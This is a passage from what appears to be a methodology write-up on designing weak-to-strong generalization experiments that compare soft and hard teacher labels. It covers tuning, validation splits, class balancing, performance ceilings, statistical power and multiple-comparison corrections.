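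Suppose a student improves from 70% to 80% on one dataset, with a ceiling of 90%, but drops from 88% to 87% on another, with a ceiling of 89%. Its PGRs are 50% and −100%, which average −25%. Averaging the accuracies first gives a PGR of 43%, which better reflects a 10-point gain and a 1-point loss.

### Giving each label type a fair trial

Soft and hard labels produce gradients of different sizes, so a learning rate and number of steps that suit one may not suit the other. Each combination of label type and student therefore needs its own tuning, with the same number of settings tried for each. This compares each label type at its best, but the difference may no longer come from the labels alone, because the tuned settings may also differ. Researchers can also run every label type with identical settings to see how much the tuning contributes.

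The tuning can't use true labels from the target task. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of their datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets. EleutherAI divided each dataset into four parts: true labels to train the teacher, weak labels to train the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop training, and true labels for the final test.

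Weak validation labels introduce their own bias, because students score higher on them by repeating the teacher's errors. The stopping rule should at least be the same for every label type. It can be based on how often the student agrees with the teacher's top class, but not on training loss, because soft and hard losses have different minimum values. Researchers could also plot each student's true accuracy against its agreement with the teacher throughout training. If the curves for soft and hard labels matched, the difference in final scores would probably come from where training stopped.

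To balance classes, Burns and colleagues randomly removed examples from the larger class whenever it made up more than 55% of a dataset. In this experiment, researchers should balance the inputs once, before splitting them, and use the same inputs for every label type. Balancing by the labels could select different inputs for each type, because the class shares differ between label types. If a teacher gave "yes" a probability of 0.4 on every input, the soft labels would contain 40% "yes" and the most-probable-class labels would contain none.

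The balance of smaller groups within the classes also matters. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed how a student's gain over its teacher depends on the share of a minority group in the teacher's data and in the student's. With enough weak labels, the student always improved on its teacher when the two shares were equal. When they differed, the gain shrank in proportion to the square of the difference, and the student could fail to improve.

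Each student also needs its own ceiling, measured with the same inputs and the same amount of tuning. If an experiment adds smoothing or further pretraining to the weakly supervised student, the ceiling should include it too, as in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiment. Otherwise, a method that improves any model would seem to help specifically with weak supervision.

### Detecting small differences

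The difference in student accuracy between soft and hard labels may be very small. *One Student Knows All Experts Know* (2022) reported ImageNet accuracy of 75.7% for a student trained with soft distillation and 75.4% with hard-label distillation. The student also had true labels, so the result doesn't predict what a weak teacher would achieve, but it suggests that measurements may have to be precise enough to detect a gap of 0.3 percentage points.

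Suppose that on 10% of the test questions, one student is right and the other is wrong. Researchers would need about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy at the 5% significance level, and about 87,000 to detect a 0.3-point difference.

These figures assume independent questions, but Burns and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, which a student is likely to get right or wrong together. A significance test should group the items from each question, or it will overstate the precision.

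More test questions don't reduce the variation between training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.9 points across runs, detecting the 1-point interaction in the invented example with the same 80% chance would take about 25 runs of each of the four combinations. Two or three runs of each would be enough to detect the 6-point difference.

The runs should also include several teachers. All students of one teacher train on the same errors, so more runs with that teacher can't show whether different errors would change the result.

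To generalise beyond one task, researchers should calculate the difference between label types on each dataset and test whether the average differs from zero. If those differences had a standard deviation of 3 points, EleutherAI's 21 datasets would give an 80% chance of detecting an average of about 1.8 points, but a much lower chance of detecting an average of 1 point.

EleutherAI used one-sided tests of the confidence loss, which test only for an improvement. Soft labels can also make a student worse, so a comparison of label types needs two-sided tests. These would roughly double EleutherAI's p values, to about .27 and .16.

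Six label types allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and one of them could easily look significant by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few comparisons in advance. Comparing soft labels with most-probable-class labels measures the total effect of the label format, and comparing soft labels with smoothed labels tests whether uniform softness can explain that effect. Comparing the strong student with the same-size student, both trained on hard labels, measures the gain that doesn't need probabilities.
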